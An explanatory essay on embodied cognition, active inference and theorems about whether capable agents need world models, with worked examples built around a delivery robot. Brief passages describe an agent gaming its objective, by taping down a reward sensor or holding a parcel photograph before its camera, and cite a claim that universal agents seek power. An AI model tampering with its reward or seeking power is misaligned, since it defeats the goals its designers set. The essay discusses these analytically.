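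One can object that the governor's arms control the engine only because their angle depends on its speed, and that this dependence is enough to count as representation. The arms do fail a more demanding test, which is whether they are a surrogate in Davis and colleagues' sense. They respond only to the engine's actual speed, so they can't show what would happen if someone doubled the load. For the narrower job of regulating the engine, their weight and shape replace all the measuring and calculating.

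### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Randall Beer chose a task that seems more relevant to minds than a governor's regulation of one quantity, because it appears to require recognition. In his 2003 simulation, an agent moves left and right along the ground as objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer analysed how the best of these agents did this.

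The agent's body is a circle 30 units across. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray's signal is stronger when the object it hits is closer. The circular objects are also 30 units across, while the diamonds have sides of 30 units and are about 42 units wide. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are more than 17 units apart at a distance of 200 units, but a diamond extends only about 6 units further than a circle on each side. The agent could therefore learn very little about an object's shape from a single early reading.

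The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. Apart from an extra scaling factor on the sensory neurons, the state $s_i$ of each neuron follows

$$\tau_i\,\dot s_i=-s_i+\sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(s_j+\theta_j)+I_i.$$

Here $\dot s_i$ is the rate at which the state changes, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ sets how easily that neuron activates, and $\sigma$ keeps its output between 0 and 1. Only the sensory neurons receive $I_i$, the input from a ray. Each state moves towards a value determined by its inputs, and a larger time constant $\tau_i$ makes it move more slowly.

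Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections instead of designing them himself. The algorithm repeatedly varied the networks' parameters and kept the variants that did well in 24 trials with falling objects. A network scored more for ending close to a circle or far from a diamond. Seven of fourteen runs produced an agent with an average score above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

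This agent first centres itself under the object, then sweeps from side to side. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops beneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses when it would normally turn back for the second time, and eventually moves away. Width has the most effect on whether the agent catches an object. When Beer tried other shapes, the agent caught most of those narrower than about 33 units and avoided most of the wider ones.

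To explain this, Beer calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move if an object stayed at a given point in its view. He repeated the calculation for every point to map which object positions would make the agent approach, retreat or stop. For both shapes, the agent would eventually stop if the object stayed within a region straight ahead. The regions that would make it retreat are much larger for diamonds and begin higher up, because a wider object reaches the outer rays sooner. As a result, the agent usually moves away from a diamond before it can stop.

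Whether the agent catches an object depends on how the agent was moving as well as on the map, because the neurons take time to respond. As a simplified example, suppose that the stopping region is 10 units wide and that an agent moving at speed $v$ coasts for a distance $v\tau$ before it stops. With $\tau=4$, an agent that enters at a speed of 2 coasts 8 units, stays under the object and catches it, but one that enters at a speed of 3 coasts 12 units, leaves the region and misses it. Beer found that the agent did make mistakes of both kinds, avoiding some circles and catching some diamonds. When he reduced the interneurons' time constants, performance dropped sharply.

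The agent's memory is therefore partly in its slowly changing neurons and partly in its position relative to the object. Its movement helps it recognize shapes, because sweeping back and forth turns a small difference in width into a difference in when each ray hits the object. The network doesn't have to identify a shape from one set of seven readings.

Beer concluded that the discrimination is a property of the network, body and environment together. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which he held the objects still. At a distance of 75 units, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, as usual, but at 50 units it did the reverse. The network responds correctly to a shape only when the shape falls normally. When Beer swapped one shape for the other partway down, he also found no single moment at which the agent decided. The agent was committed to catching at some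 points and uncommitted at later ones, and its choice became stable only near the end.

Beer tested two predictions from his analysis. The first was that the agent would start catching diamonds again if they were much wider than any in its evolution, with one range of widths beginning at about 48 units and another at about 59. The second was that briefly cutting one connection between two interneurons at the right moment would make the agent avoid circles. Both predictions were correct, which is strong evidence that Beer understood this agent. He had not yet studied whether other networks solve the task in the same way.

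Beer found no detectors for circles or corners and no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented the object's width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. These results don't rule out a more complicated code spread across the network.

### Things the sensors cannot reach

In his commentary on this work, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called it a tour de force of detailed modelling. He had already helped to set out the main objection to treating such examples as a guide to minds in general. In *Doing without representing?* (1994), Clark and Toribio argued that the anti-representational models had all dealt with tasks in which the agent could rely on the thing it was responding to, and they called other tasks "representation-hungry".

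One group of these tasks involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. To choose a route to an office upstairs, the delivery robot has to take account of a lift it can't see. To decide whether to leave early, it may have to consider what would happen if the lift broke down. Another group involves properties with no consistent physical sign. Overdue parcels, for example, can be any size or colour, so the robot has to treat very different sensor readings alike and very similar ones differently. Clark and Toribio argued that in both groups the agent needs an internal state that stands in for what its sensors don't supply.

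Beer accepted that this criticism was partly right, since his falling objects never left the scene. But he argued that an agent can respond differently to the same input, or act in anticipation of later events, with only internal state, which all sorts of physical systems have. He thought that calling every such state a representation would make the word meaningless. This is a good reason not to infer representation from memory alone, but it doesn't explain how a robot could choose between two lifts that are both out of sight unless some part of its state corresponded to each lift.

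Kirsh conceded more of ordinary activity, agreeing that a creature that knows where and when to look can often do without a world model. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, can let the pieces and gaps on the table guide each placement. His objection concerned concepts, which he defined by the ability to recognise a property that different things share and to consider whether something else might have it too. A robot with terms for 20 objects and 10 properties can form 200 simple judgements from those 30 terms, while a robot with a separate module for each combination might need 200 modules.

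Brooks also argued that reasoning was too slow and fragile to control most behaviour. Kirsh gave speech as a counterexample, since people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. He thought this choice must involve concepts, although nobody knew how. The example shows that using concepts can be fast, but not that concepts are involved in walking or picking up a can.

### Toto's landmarks

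Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks at MIT, combined the two approaches in a robot called Toto, described in *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* (1992). Toto had a ring of sonar sensors and a compass. Its lower layers followed walls and, like Allen's, avoided obstacles. Another layer detected steady patterns, such as a wall on the left, a wall on the right, or a corridor.

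When Toto found a new landmark, an unused module became the behaviour for it. The module stored the landmark's type, compass direction, and approximate length and position, and formed a link to the previous landmark. All the landmark modules compared their stored descriptions with the current sensor readings at the same time, and the one that matched became active. Because many corridors look alike, the active module also sent a signal to its neighbour in the direction of travel, priming it to become active next.

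To send Toto somewhere, a person selected a landmark, and that landmark's module sent out a call. Each module passed the call to its neighbours and added its own length. Suppose Toto is in a corridor on a loop, and the call reaches that corridor one way through two walls, 6 and 8 metres long, and the other way through a single 10-metre wall. Toto sets off towards the 10-metre wall, because 10 metres is less than 14. The modules repeated their calls as Toto moved, so no part of the robot had to store a complete route.

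Toto's body kept this map small. The robot always followed walls, so it could describe a place with a few rough values instead of an accurate floor plan. Moving along the walls also produced the steady readings that identified each landmark. The modules worked in parallel, so the time Toto needed to recognise a place did not grow with the number of places it knew.

Toto meets Clark and Toribio's condition for representation. It could head for a corridor on the far side of a building, beyond the range of its sensors, only because one of its modules stood in for that corridor. It also had a world model in the sense used in these comparisons, since it could use its links to predict which landmark it would reach next if it went in a given direction. This is good evidence that a robot built on Brooks's principles needs stand-ins for goals its sensors can't detect.

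But the example also supports Brooks, because Toto had no central map and no separate planner to read one. The same modules stored the landmarks, recognised them and guided the robot. Toto's landmarks also fall well short of concepts in Kirsh's sense. The robot could find its way to a particular corridor, but it could not combine "corridor" with a new property, such as "closed on Sundays", and apply the combination elsewhere.

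### Brooks on robots that learn

Matarić chose which types of landmark Toto could recognise. Many engineers now expect robots to learn such distinctions from data, in some cases with the learned world models covered in a later section. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objected to a popular version of this plan, in which companies train humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work.

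A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and a video records none of their signals. Brooks argued that earlier successes in learning from large amounts of speech, image and text data depended on people first finding a suitable way to capture and prepare that data. He saw no comparable tradition for touch. As with the chair and the bananas, he was asking how much of the work people had done before the program started.

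His argument is strongest for tasks in which touch provides information that sight can't, such as whether an object is about to slip. It is weaker where a camera can provide the same information, and it doesn't apply to a robot that learns from touch sensors in its own hands. Such a robot would have to collect much of its data by handling objects itself, and engineers would still have to decide what its sensors should measure.

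## Active inference: a model kept by a body

Brooks argued that robots should use the world as its own model. Active inference also starts with a body that has to act, but it gives that body a model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the approach from a more general claim, the free-energy principle. On this account, an organism stays alive by using a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce its sensations.

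The argument begins with the narrow limits within which bodies work. A healthy person's temperature stays close to 37 °C whether the air is at −10 °C or 40 °C. If the person's model gives a high probability to the sensations of a healthy body, then freezing and starving produce improbable sensations, and someone who acts to avoid improbable sensations will tend to survive. (The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had already described organisms as regulators of this kind, and the next section discusses his theorem with Roger Conant about regulators and models.)

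### Free energy and a warning light

The usual measure of how improbable an observation $o$ is under a model is its surprise, $-\ln p(o)$. Calculating it means adding up every hidden cause that could have produced $o$, which is rarely practical. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief $q(s)$ about the hidden state $s$ and minimises a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the standard definition of this quantity, the variational free energy:

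$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\bigl[\ln q(s)-\ln p(s,o)\bigr]=D_{KL}\bigl[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\bigr]-\ln p(o).$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and the exact answer from Bayes' rule. The second is the surprise.

Suppose the delivery robot's battery is equally likely to be low or charged. A warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if the battery is low and 0.2 if it is charged. The light comes on. The joint probabilities of the light with each state are then 0.4 and 0.1, and if the robot keeps its old belief of one half, its free energy is

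$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.916.$$

| Belief that the battery is low | Free energy | Error in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (before updating) | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0.80 (exact posterior) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.787 | 0.094 |

The free energy is lowest at the exact posterior, and overconfidence raises it again. The remaining 0.693 is the surprise of seeing the light at all, and no change of belief can reduce it. Despite the name, none of these numbers measures physical energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that Friston's early writings often conflated variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy, which confused many readers.

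To reduce the surprise itself, the robot has to act, and its model has to assign some observations a higher probability than others. If the model gives a charged battery a probability of 95%, a lit warning light has a surprise of 1.47 and an unlit one 0.26, so the robot can reduce its surprise by recharging. But the same 95% assumption distorts its perception. When the light comes on, the robot will now assign an 83% probability to the battery being charged. Designers can avoid this wishful thinking by keeping the agent's preferences separate from its expectations and using the preferences only to evaluate future observations.

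### Choosing actions by expected free energy

For each possible policy $\pi$, here a sequence of actions, the agent calculates an expected free energy and chooses the policy with the lowest. One common form is

$$G(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln q(s\mid\pi)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln p(o\mid \text{preferences})\bigr].$$

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the two parts as expected information gain and expected value. The first is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. The second is how well the observations it expects match its preferences.

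Suppose the robot has one push left before the builders scrap it. Its preferences give a probability of 0.9 to seeing a door open and 0.1 to seeing it stay shut. The left door sticks at random and opens half the time, so the robot would learn nothing by pushing it. The right door has a 30% chance of being unlocked, and a push will show whether it is. The left door's expected free energy is 1.20. The right door matches the preferences less well and scores 1.64 on that count, but the robot subtracts 0.61 for the information it would gain, which leaves an expected free energy of 1.03. It therefore pushes the right door, although that door is less likely to open and the robot can never use what it learns.

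AIXI would push the left door, because information has no value in its last cycle. If the robot's preference for an open door were stronger, say 0.999, it would also push the left door, since the scores would become 3.45 for the left door and 4.22 for the right. How much the agent explores therefore depends on how strong its preferences are.

*The World Is Bigger!* objects that minimising free energy favours highly predictable states. If so, the robot might do best by staying in a dark cupboard. The information term gives the robot a reason to leave as long as it has something to learn, but after that only its preferences can give it one.

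It is much less clear whether the free-energy principle requires this formula. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive the four formulas in common use from a single definition. They derived all four from a definition that nobody had justified, but only two from another that had a justification. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues build on a result that turns expected free energy into ordinary variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the generative model. This makes the mathematics more uniform, but the designer still has to supply the agent's curiosity.

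### Levels, precision and the body's interior

Predictive processing, a related account of the brain, arranges the generative model in levels. Each level predicts the activity of the one below, and the prediction errors travel upwards to correct the level that made the prediction. In the delivery robot, a high level might represent which floor the robot is on, a middle level the corridor ahead, and a low level the next camera image. The higher levels change slowly, so they also serve as memory.

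Each error has a weight, its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. If the robot expects a door at a distance $\mu$ with precision $\pi_\mu$, and its sonar gives a distance $o$ with precision $\pi_o$, the new estimate is

$$\mu+\frac{\pi_o}{\pi_o+\pi_\mu}\,(o-\mu).$$

Suppose the robot expects the door at 10 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the sonar gives 12 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The precisions are 4 and 1, so the estimate moves to 10.4 metres. If the sonar's standard deviation were 0.25 metres, the estimate would move to 11.6. A belief therefore consists of at least two numbers, as it does in NARS, and the agent has to learn how reliable each source is, as well as the value it gives.

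The same scheme can apply to interoception, the sensing of the body's interior. Just as the robot can't observe the lock directly, a brain can't observe its blood sugar directly and must infer it from signals such as hunger. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris, in *Being a Beast Machine* (2018), argue that the brain's predictions about the body serve mainly to control it, and that accuracy matters only as far as it helps with control. For instance, a brain might raise blood pressure just before a person stands up, preventing a drop it would otherwise have to correct. Seth and Tsakiris also trace the experience of being a self to this regulation, a claim that is much harder to test.

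In Corbacho's model of the frog, hunger was a number given by an equation. In active inference, hunger is a hidden state, so the agent can be wrong about its own needs, as the robot was when it disbelieved its warning light. The body also plays a larger role than in AIXI, since it supplies the preferences and its condition is one of the main things the agent has to model.

The agent's knowledge is a set of probabilities that describe how hidden states change, how they produce sensations, and which sensations the agent prefers. The agent updates its beliefs about the present state with every observation, and updates the probabilities more slowly. It does not need a log of the past, because its current beliefs and learned probabilities serve as its memory.

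### Preferences in place of a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward signal from outside the agent scores outcomes. An active inference agent instead has its preferences inside its generative model, as de Vries (2026) explains in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, accordingly describes active inference as a way to choose actions without specifying a reward.

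The mathematical difference between rewards and preferences is small. If opening a door earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, preferences of 0.73 and 0.27 rank the outcomes the same way, because their logarithms also differ by about 1. Those numbers still have to come from a designer or from evolution. But nobody needs to send the agent a reward signal, so there is no reward sensor on the office shelf for the robot to tape down.

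The robot could still cheat in other ways, depending on what its preferences are about. If it prefers a certain camera image, such as a parcel on a desk, a photograph of a parcel held in front of the lens would satisfy it. Preferences can instead be about hidden states, as in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020), where the agent expects in advance to visit the states it prefers. The photograph would then work only if the robot inferred from it that the parcel was there. But if the robot replaces its model with one that has different states, it faces de Blanc's ontological crisis. AIXI avoids this crisis because its goal is defined only over percepts.

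### Two working agents

The most concrete recent test on a physical robot is in Fujii and Murata's *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025). Their robot arm learned from demonstrations by people who operated it remotely. It then used one camera to move a red and a blue ball between a dish, a pan and a pot with a lid. Its model has slow states with a time constant of 32 steps, about six seconds, and fast states with a time constant of 4 steps, under one second. Fujii and Murata expected the slow states to represent where the balls and the lid were, and the fast states to represent passing detail.

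They also compressed the demonstrated movements into 64 abstract actions of about ten seconds each. A second model predicts the slow state each action will lead to, so the robot can compare all 64 in 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when predicting the results step by step. The robot gets its goal as an image and picks the action with the lowest expected free energy.

| Version | Success in 164 trials |
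|---|---|
| Full system | 70.7% |
| Without separate slow and fast states | 51.2% |
| Without the model of abstract actions | 37.2% |
| Diffusion policy, a standard way to imitate demonstrations | 24.4% |

This is good evidence that the form of the model matters, because the second and third versions also minimised expected free energy. Most of the full system's failures came from wrong predictions. In one, the robot closed its gripper on nothing, but the system still predicted that the ball would arrive. On a larger simulated benchmark, the full system scored 37.5% against the diffusion policy's 34.8%, a smaller lead than before, and it failed every attempt to switch the light bulb on or off.

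Fujii and Murata tested exploration by closing the pot's lid, so that the robot could not see whether there was a ball inside, and comparing two actions. With a preference precision of 100, the robot moved the visible ball towards its goal. With a precision of 0.0001, it opened the lid to look. But they set both values by hand, a million-fold change, and did not test whether looking helped the robot complete a task.

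*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games without neural networks. It starts by assuming that images consist of objects that move in simple ways and occasionally interact. When no existing category adequately explains what it sees, it creates a new one. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge categories and keeps a merger only if this lowers expected free energy. AXIOM thus has a test for when to create or merge units of knowledge, which NARS and schema-based learning lacked.

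The researchers gave AXIOM and two strong neural-network agents, BBF and DreamerV3, 10,000 steps of experience in each of ten games. AXIOM's average score was higher than both rivals' in six games, level with the better rival's in two, and lower than both in Cross and Drive. (According to the paper's text, AXIOM matched or beat both in all ten games, but the paper's table contradicts this.) AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Merging was essential in some games. Without it, the score in Hunt fell from 206 to 48.

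The paper also reports that removing the information-gain term raised the average score in eight of the ten games, which is awkward for the theory. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and a longer test might have rewarded early exploration more. Still, AXIOM's advantage seems to come more from the assumptions about objects that its designers built in than from the curiosity that distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning. AXIOM also relies on the game to supply its reward, which it treats as one more thing to predict.

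### How close is this to AIXI?

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separated active inference into parts and compared them with those of a universal agent. The belief parts can match in the special case where the "hidden state" is the whole history. Each new state is then the old history plus one action and percept, so the active inference agent has only the next percept to predict. If it and the universal agent start with the same hypotheses and update exactly, they make the same predictions and give the hypotheses the same weights.

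In this comparison, which covers finite settings, a universal agent has a separate state for every history. Most active inference agents have far fewer states, which their designers have to choose. Even then, exact updating requires summing over every possible sequence of past states, about a billion terms for two states and 30 cycles, so these agents use an approximate belief $q$. Biehl and his co-authors also showed that other objectives, such as seeking knowledge, can replace expected free energy without changing the rest of the machinery.

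Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that AIXI's rule for choosing actions is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected free energy. They convert the value $Q$ of each action into a probability proportional to $e^Q$, so the best action is also the most probable. But the same conversion works for any way of scoring actions, so it can't show that AIXI is curious. Their free energy also measures the divergence between two distributions in the opposite direction from the usual one (in the warning-light example, the two directions give 0.223 and 0.193). They mark the step that splits this free energy into parts as approximate.

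The robot's last push is a counterexample to the equivalence. The robot chose the door less likely to open because it wanted information. On that push, AIXI would choose the door more likely to open, as long as an open door earns more reward than a shut one. The two rules can agree when the agent has time to use what it learns, because AIXI values information for the reward it will bring later.

Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that universal agents seek power even when it brings no extra reward, because these agents maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. This argument relies on a term they added to Self-AIXI's rule. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also finds empowerment and expected free energy closely related, but cites a narrower claim, that empowerment is a special case of active inference when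 all policies are equally risky.

### In the organism or in the description?

An engineer can point to the part of AXIOM that stores its categories, but nobody can do this for an animal's generative model. Zhang et al. (2025) report behavioural and neural evidence of active inference in people making decisions under uncertainty, but such evidence can show that a model fits what a brain does without showing that the brain contains the model.

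Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Friston, in *A Tale of Two Densities* (2020), accept part of this. On their enactive reading, an organism's internal states encode its current belief $q$, but the organism enacts the generative model $p$ through the way it lives in its surroundings, rather than storing it in its brain. The robot with the warning light could work this way if it had a register for the probability that its battery is low, and a circuit that moves the register from 0.5 to 0.8 when the light comes on. It would not store the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 anywhere.

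Friston's more ambitious argument tries to derive inference from physics, using Markov blankets. A system's Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates it statistically from everything else, so that once the blanket's state is known, the inside provides no further information about the outside. A robot's sensors and motors are the obvious candidates. Friston argued that the inside of any persisting system with a Markov blanket will appear to infer what lies outside it.

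In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this argument conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a statistical model and depends on which variables the scientist includes. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its world. They also distinguished a scientist's inference with a model from an organism's inference within one, and argued that the mathematics of the first doesn't establish the second. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, criticised both distinctions. He argued against the second by appealing to instrumentalism, which treats scientific models as tools and not as literal descriptions. On that view, scientists can keep using the models but must give up much of the claim that organisms literally have them.

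*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines the derivation and proves that neither of two definitions of a blanket in Friston's papers implies the other. Some of the papers define a blanket by influence, so that inside and outside affect each other only through it. Others define it by statistics, so that inside and outside are independent given the blanket's present state. The critique's counterexamples are simple linear systems, but a robot that remembers which door is locked also shows that the first definition can hold without the second. The lock affects the robot's memory only through its sensors, which satisfies the first definition. An hour later, the camera shows two identical doors while the memory still matches the lock, so the second definition fails. The same happens with any agent that remembers something it can't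 currently sense.

They also gave a counterexample to the original lemma that describes the inside of such a system as minimising free energy. They found that, under one set of extra assumptions in a later paper, the sensory variables can't directly affect the inside, so it is doubtful that they are sensors. They left open whether someone could repair the argument, and noted that their criticisms don't affect agents whose designers simply assume that the agents minimise free energy. AXIOM and the robot arm are agents of this kind.

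In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the assumptions on weakly coupled linear systems, which are among the simplest cases, and found that they held only in a very narrow range. The systems that met them lacked the asymmetry between perceiving and acting that is normal in living things. A central step in the derivation also required the system to be effectively cut off from the history of its interactions, which is hard to reconcile with learning.

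Defenders have replied by loosening the definition of a Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a related criticism, that some interesting systems have no blanket, by arguing that nearly all systems with enough variables have one if it only has to separate inside from outside approximately. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to the assumption that blankets stay still, and allows them to move and exchange matter, as the edge of a candle flame does. These replies extend the principle to more systems but make it less informative about minds, because if a flame has a blanket too, having one can't be what makes an animal a knower.

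Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a position between the two sides. They treat a model as something an observer attributes to a system, but the patterns that make the attribution possible are real features of the system. On this view, two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same animal without either being wrong.

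## Two theorems on whether a capable agent must have a model

Virgo and colleagues base their position on a theorem about regulators, systems that keep something within acceptable limits. It succeeds a well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, published as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Taken literally, that title would mean that Brooks's robot Allen was a model of the room it moved through, although Allen never stored the position of a desk. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a separate theorem, in *General agents contain world models*, about agents that can pursue many different goals. Their theorem gives a much stronger reason to think that such agents must know how their environment works.

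### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to a system's state with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator's task is to minimise the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Suppose a controller detects whether the weather is mild, cool or freezing and sets a building's heating to low, medium or high. Low is comfortable only in mild weather, medium only in cool weather, and high in both cool and freezing weather. If the controller always makes the building comfortable, the outcome's entropy is zero.

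In cool weather, this controller could choose randomly between medium and high without affecting the outcome. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to the same state with the same action, so that the action is a function of the state. They called this function a model. It can assign the same action to different states, as when a controller uses high in both cool and freezing weather. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) accordingly describes the regulator as a homomorphic image of the system, meaning a copy that may leave out some differences. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes it as isomorphic, meaning an exact one-to-one copy, which is more than the theorem establishes.

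The title also overstates the theorem, which doesn't cover the coin-tossing controller even though that controller is a good regulator. Richens and colleagues add that the function can be constant. If a building is so well insulated that medium is always comfortable, the simplest controller leaves the heating on medium whatever the weather, yet it is a model of the weather on this definition. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, because a controller that kept the building freezing all year would also make the outcome perfectly predictable.

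The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system. The delivery robot can't see the lock, so it needs a memory and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as saying that a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbances if it is to regulate perfectly against a whole class of them. Suppose a worn wheel turns the delivery robot 1 degree to the left in every cycle. If the robot corrects half of its heading error each time, it settles 2 degrees off course, because only an error of 2 degrees produces a correction of 1. A register that slowly accumulates past errors solves this by growing until it supplies the 1-degree correction by itself. With no error left to add, the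 register then stays constant, as the disturbance does, and in this sense it is an internal model of the disturbance. A disturbance that swung from side to side would need a register that oscillated at the same rate.

This is a more specific claim about what is inside a controller, but Virgo and colleagues thought such results needed strong assumptions. Their earlier work on the principle required the controller to observe its environment fully. They then proved a theorem for agents with limited senses by changing what counts as a model.

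### A heater that believes the room is warm

In this setting, the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent changes its state in response. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. Because the good set covers both states, the definition applies both to a thermostat that regulates a room and to an animal that regulates its own temperature.

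For example, a heater can be on or off, and the room it heats can be warm or cold. The heater acts first, and the room becomes warm if the heater is on and cold if it is off. The heater then responds to the temperature reading, turning off if the room is warm and on if it is cold.

| Heater and room now | Room after the heater acts | Heater after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Off, warm | Cold | On |
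| On, cold | Warm | Off |
| Off, cold | Cold | On |
| On, warm | Warm | Off |

Suppose the observer wants the heater to be off whenever the room is warm and on whenever it is cold. The first two rows of the table lead to each other, so {(off, warm), (on, cold)} is a regulating set.

The belief map assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. If $R$ is the regulating set, $x$ a state of the agent and $y$ a state of the environment, then

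$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

Here $\psi(\text{off})$ contains only "warm", so the observer interprets "off" as the belief that the room is warm. Similarly, the observer interprets "on" as the belief that it is cold.

These labels would mean little if the beliefs changed in ways that made no sense. Virgo and colleagues therefore require them to change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the room is warm and the heater is off can work out that the room will be cold next. The heater does switch to "on", the state that the observer interprets as "cold", so it passes. In general, let $r(x)$ be the agent's action, $e$ the function that gives the environment's new state $y'$ and the reading $s$, and $u(x,s)$ the agent's next state. The condition is

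$$\{\,y' : e(y,r(x))=(y',s)\ \text{for some } y\in\psi(x)\,\}\subseteq\psi(u(x,s)).$$

The left-hand side contains every state still possible after the reading. The new belief must include all of them but may include others, so the agent is allowed to forget.

The proof mostly rewrites one definition as another. The regulating set is closed, which means that if the pair $(x,y)$ belongs to it, the next pair does too. In terms of beliefs, this is the condition above, that if the true state is among those the agent considers possible now, the next true state will be among those it considers possible then. The regulating set is non-empty exactly when the agent has at least one state with a consistent belief. It lies inside the good set exactly when everything the agent considers possible counts as success. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having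 beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and always believing that its goal is satisfied.

The observer's choices affect which beliefs the interpretation attributes to the heater. If every combination of heater and room counts as success, all four form a regulating set, since nothing can leave it. "Off" then occurs with both warm and cold, so the interpretation attributes no belief about the room to the heater, even though its machinery and behaviour are unchanged. An interpretation can also attribute a false belief. The first one does this when the heater is initially off in a cold room, because it attributes the belief that the room is warm until the heater's state changes after one cycle.

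The beliefs only distinguish possible states from impossible ones, and the environment has to be deterministic, so the theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot's belief that the left door is locked with probability 5/6. Virgo and colleagues wrote that extending the theorem to random environments was not obvious.

### Why a doorstop has a model too

Virgo and colleagues show how little the theorem requires by applying it to a doorstop, which has one state and no senses. If the door stays where people want it, there is a regulating set, and the theorem attributes to the doorstop an unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in that set. They call this model trivial because nothing in it depends on the doorstop's state, and they don't recommend taking it seriously.

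A heater jammed in the "on" position is another example. Its model is trivial, because its only belief is that the room is warm. If the goal is a warm room, it succeeds, since it keeps the room warm forever. The two-state heater has beliefs that track the room, but it fails at this goal because it turns itself off as soon as the room is warm.

Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers should always start by building a model of the system. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice. As a contrasting case, they describe a detective who rules out suspects by searching for clues and questioning witnesses, and whose beliefs have to change with the findings. The delivery robot also rules out possibilities, on a smaller scale. If its doors never stick, it starts by treating both locks as possible, and a failed push on the left leaves only one possible.

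Beer's simulated agent and many simple robots lie somewhere between the doorstop and the detective. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment, but they have no measure of this yet, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular robot's model contributes to its behaviour. The theorem removes the apparent conflict between Conant and Ashby's title and robots that work without a model, but only by defining "model" so broadly that having one is no achievement.

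### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues required much more of an agent, and the model they derived is more informative. Their agent receives a goal as an input and tries to achieve it. A basic goal is to reach a certain condition now, in the next cycle, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of basic ones, and a goal's depth is the number of steps in its sequence. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to do it.

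The agent can be imperfect. If its failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least 90% of the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that never change. The agent must be deterministic and always able to see the current state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes any environment where the robot can destroy its computer with an anvil.

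They defined a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They proved that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first action can calculate such an estimate.

The method has the agent choose between two bets on the same experiment. Suppose the unlocked door, which opens four times in five, shuts itself after every push. The robot meets its goal if it turns left and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than $k$ times in ten pushes. The pushes are the same either way, so the first turn only shows which result the robot is betting on.

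| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
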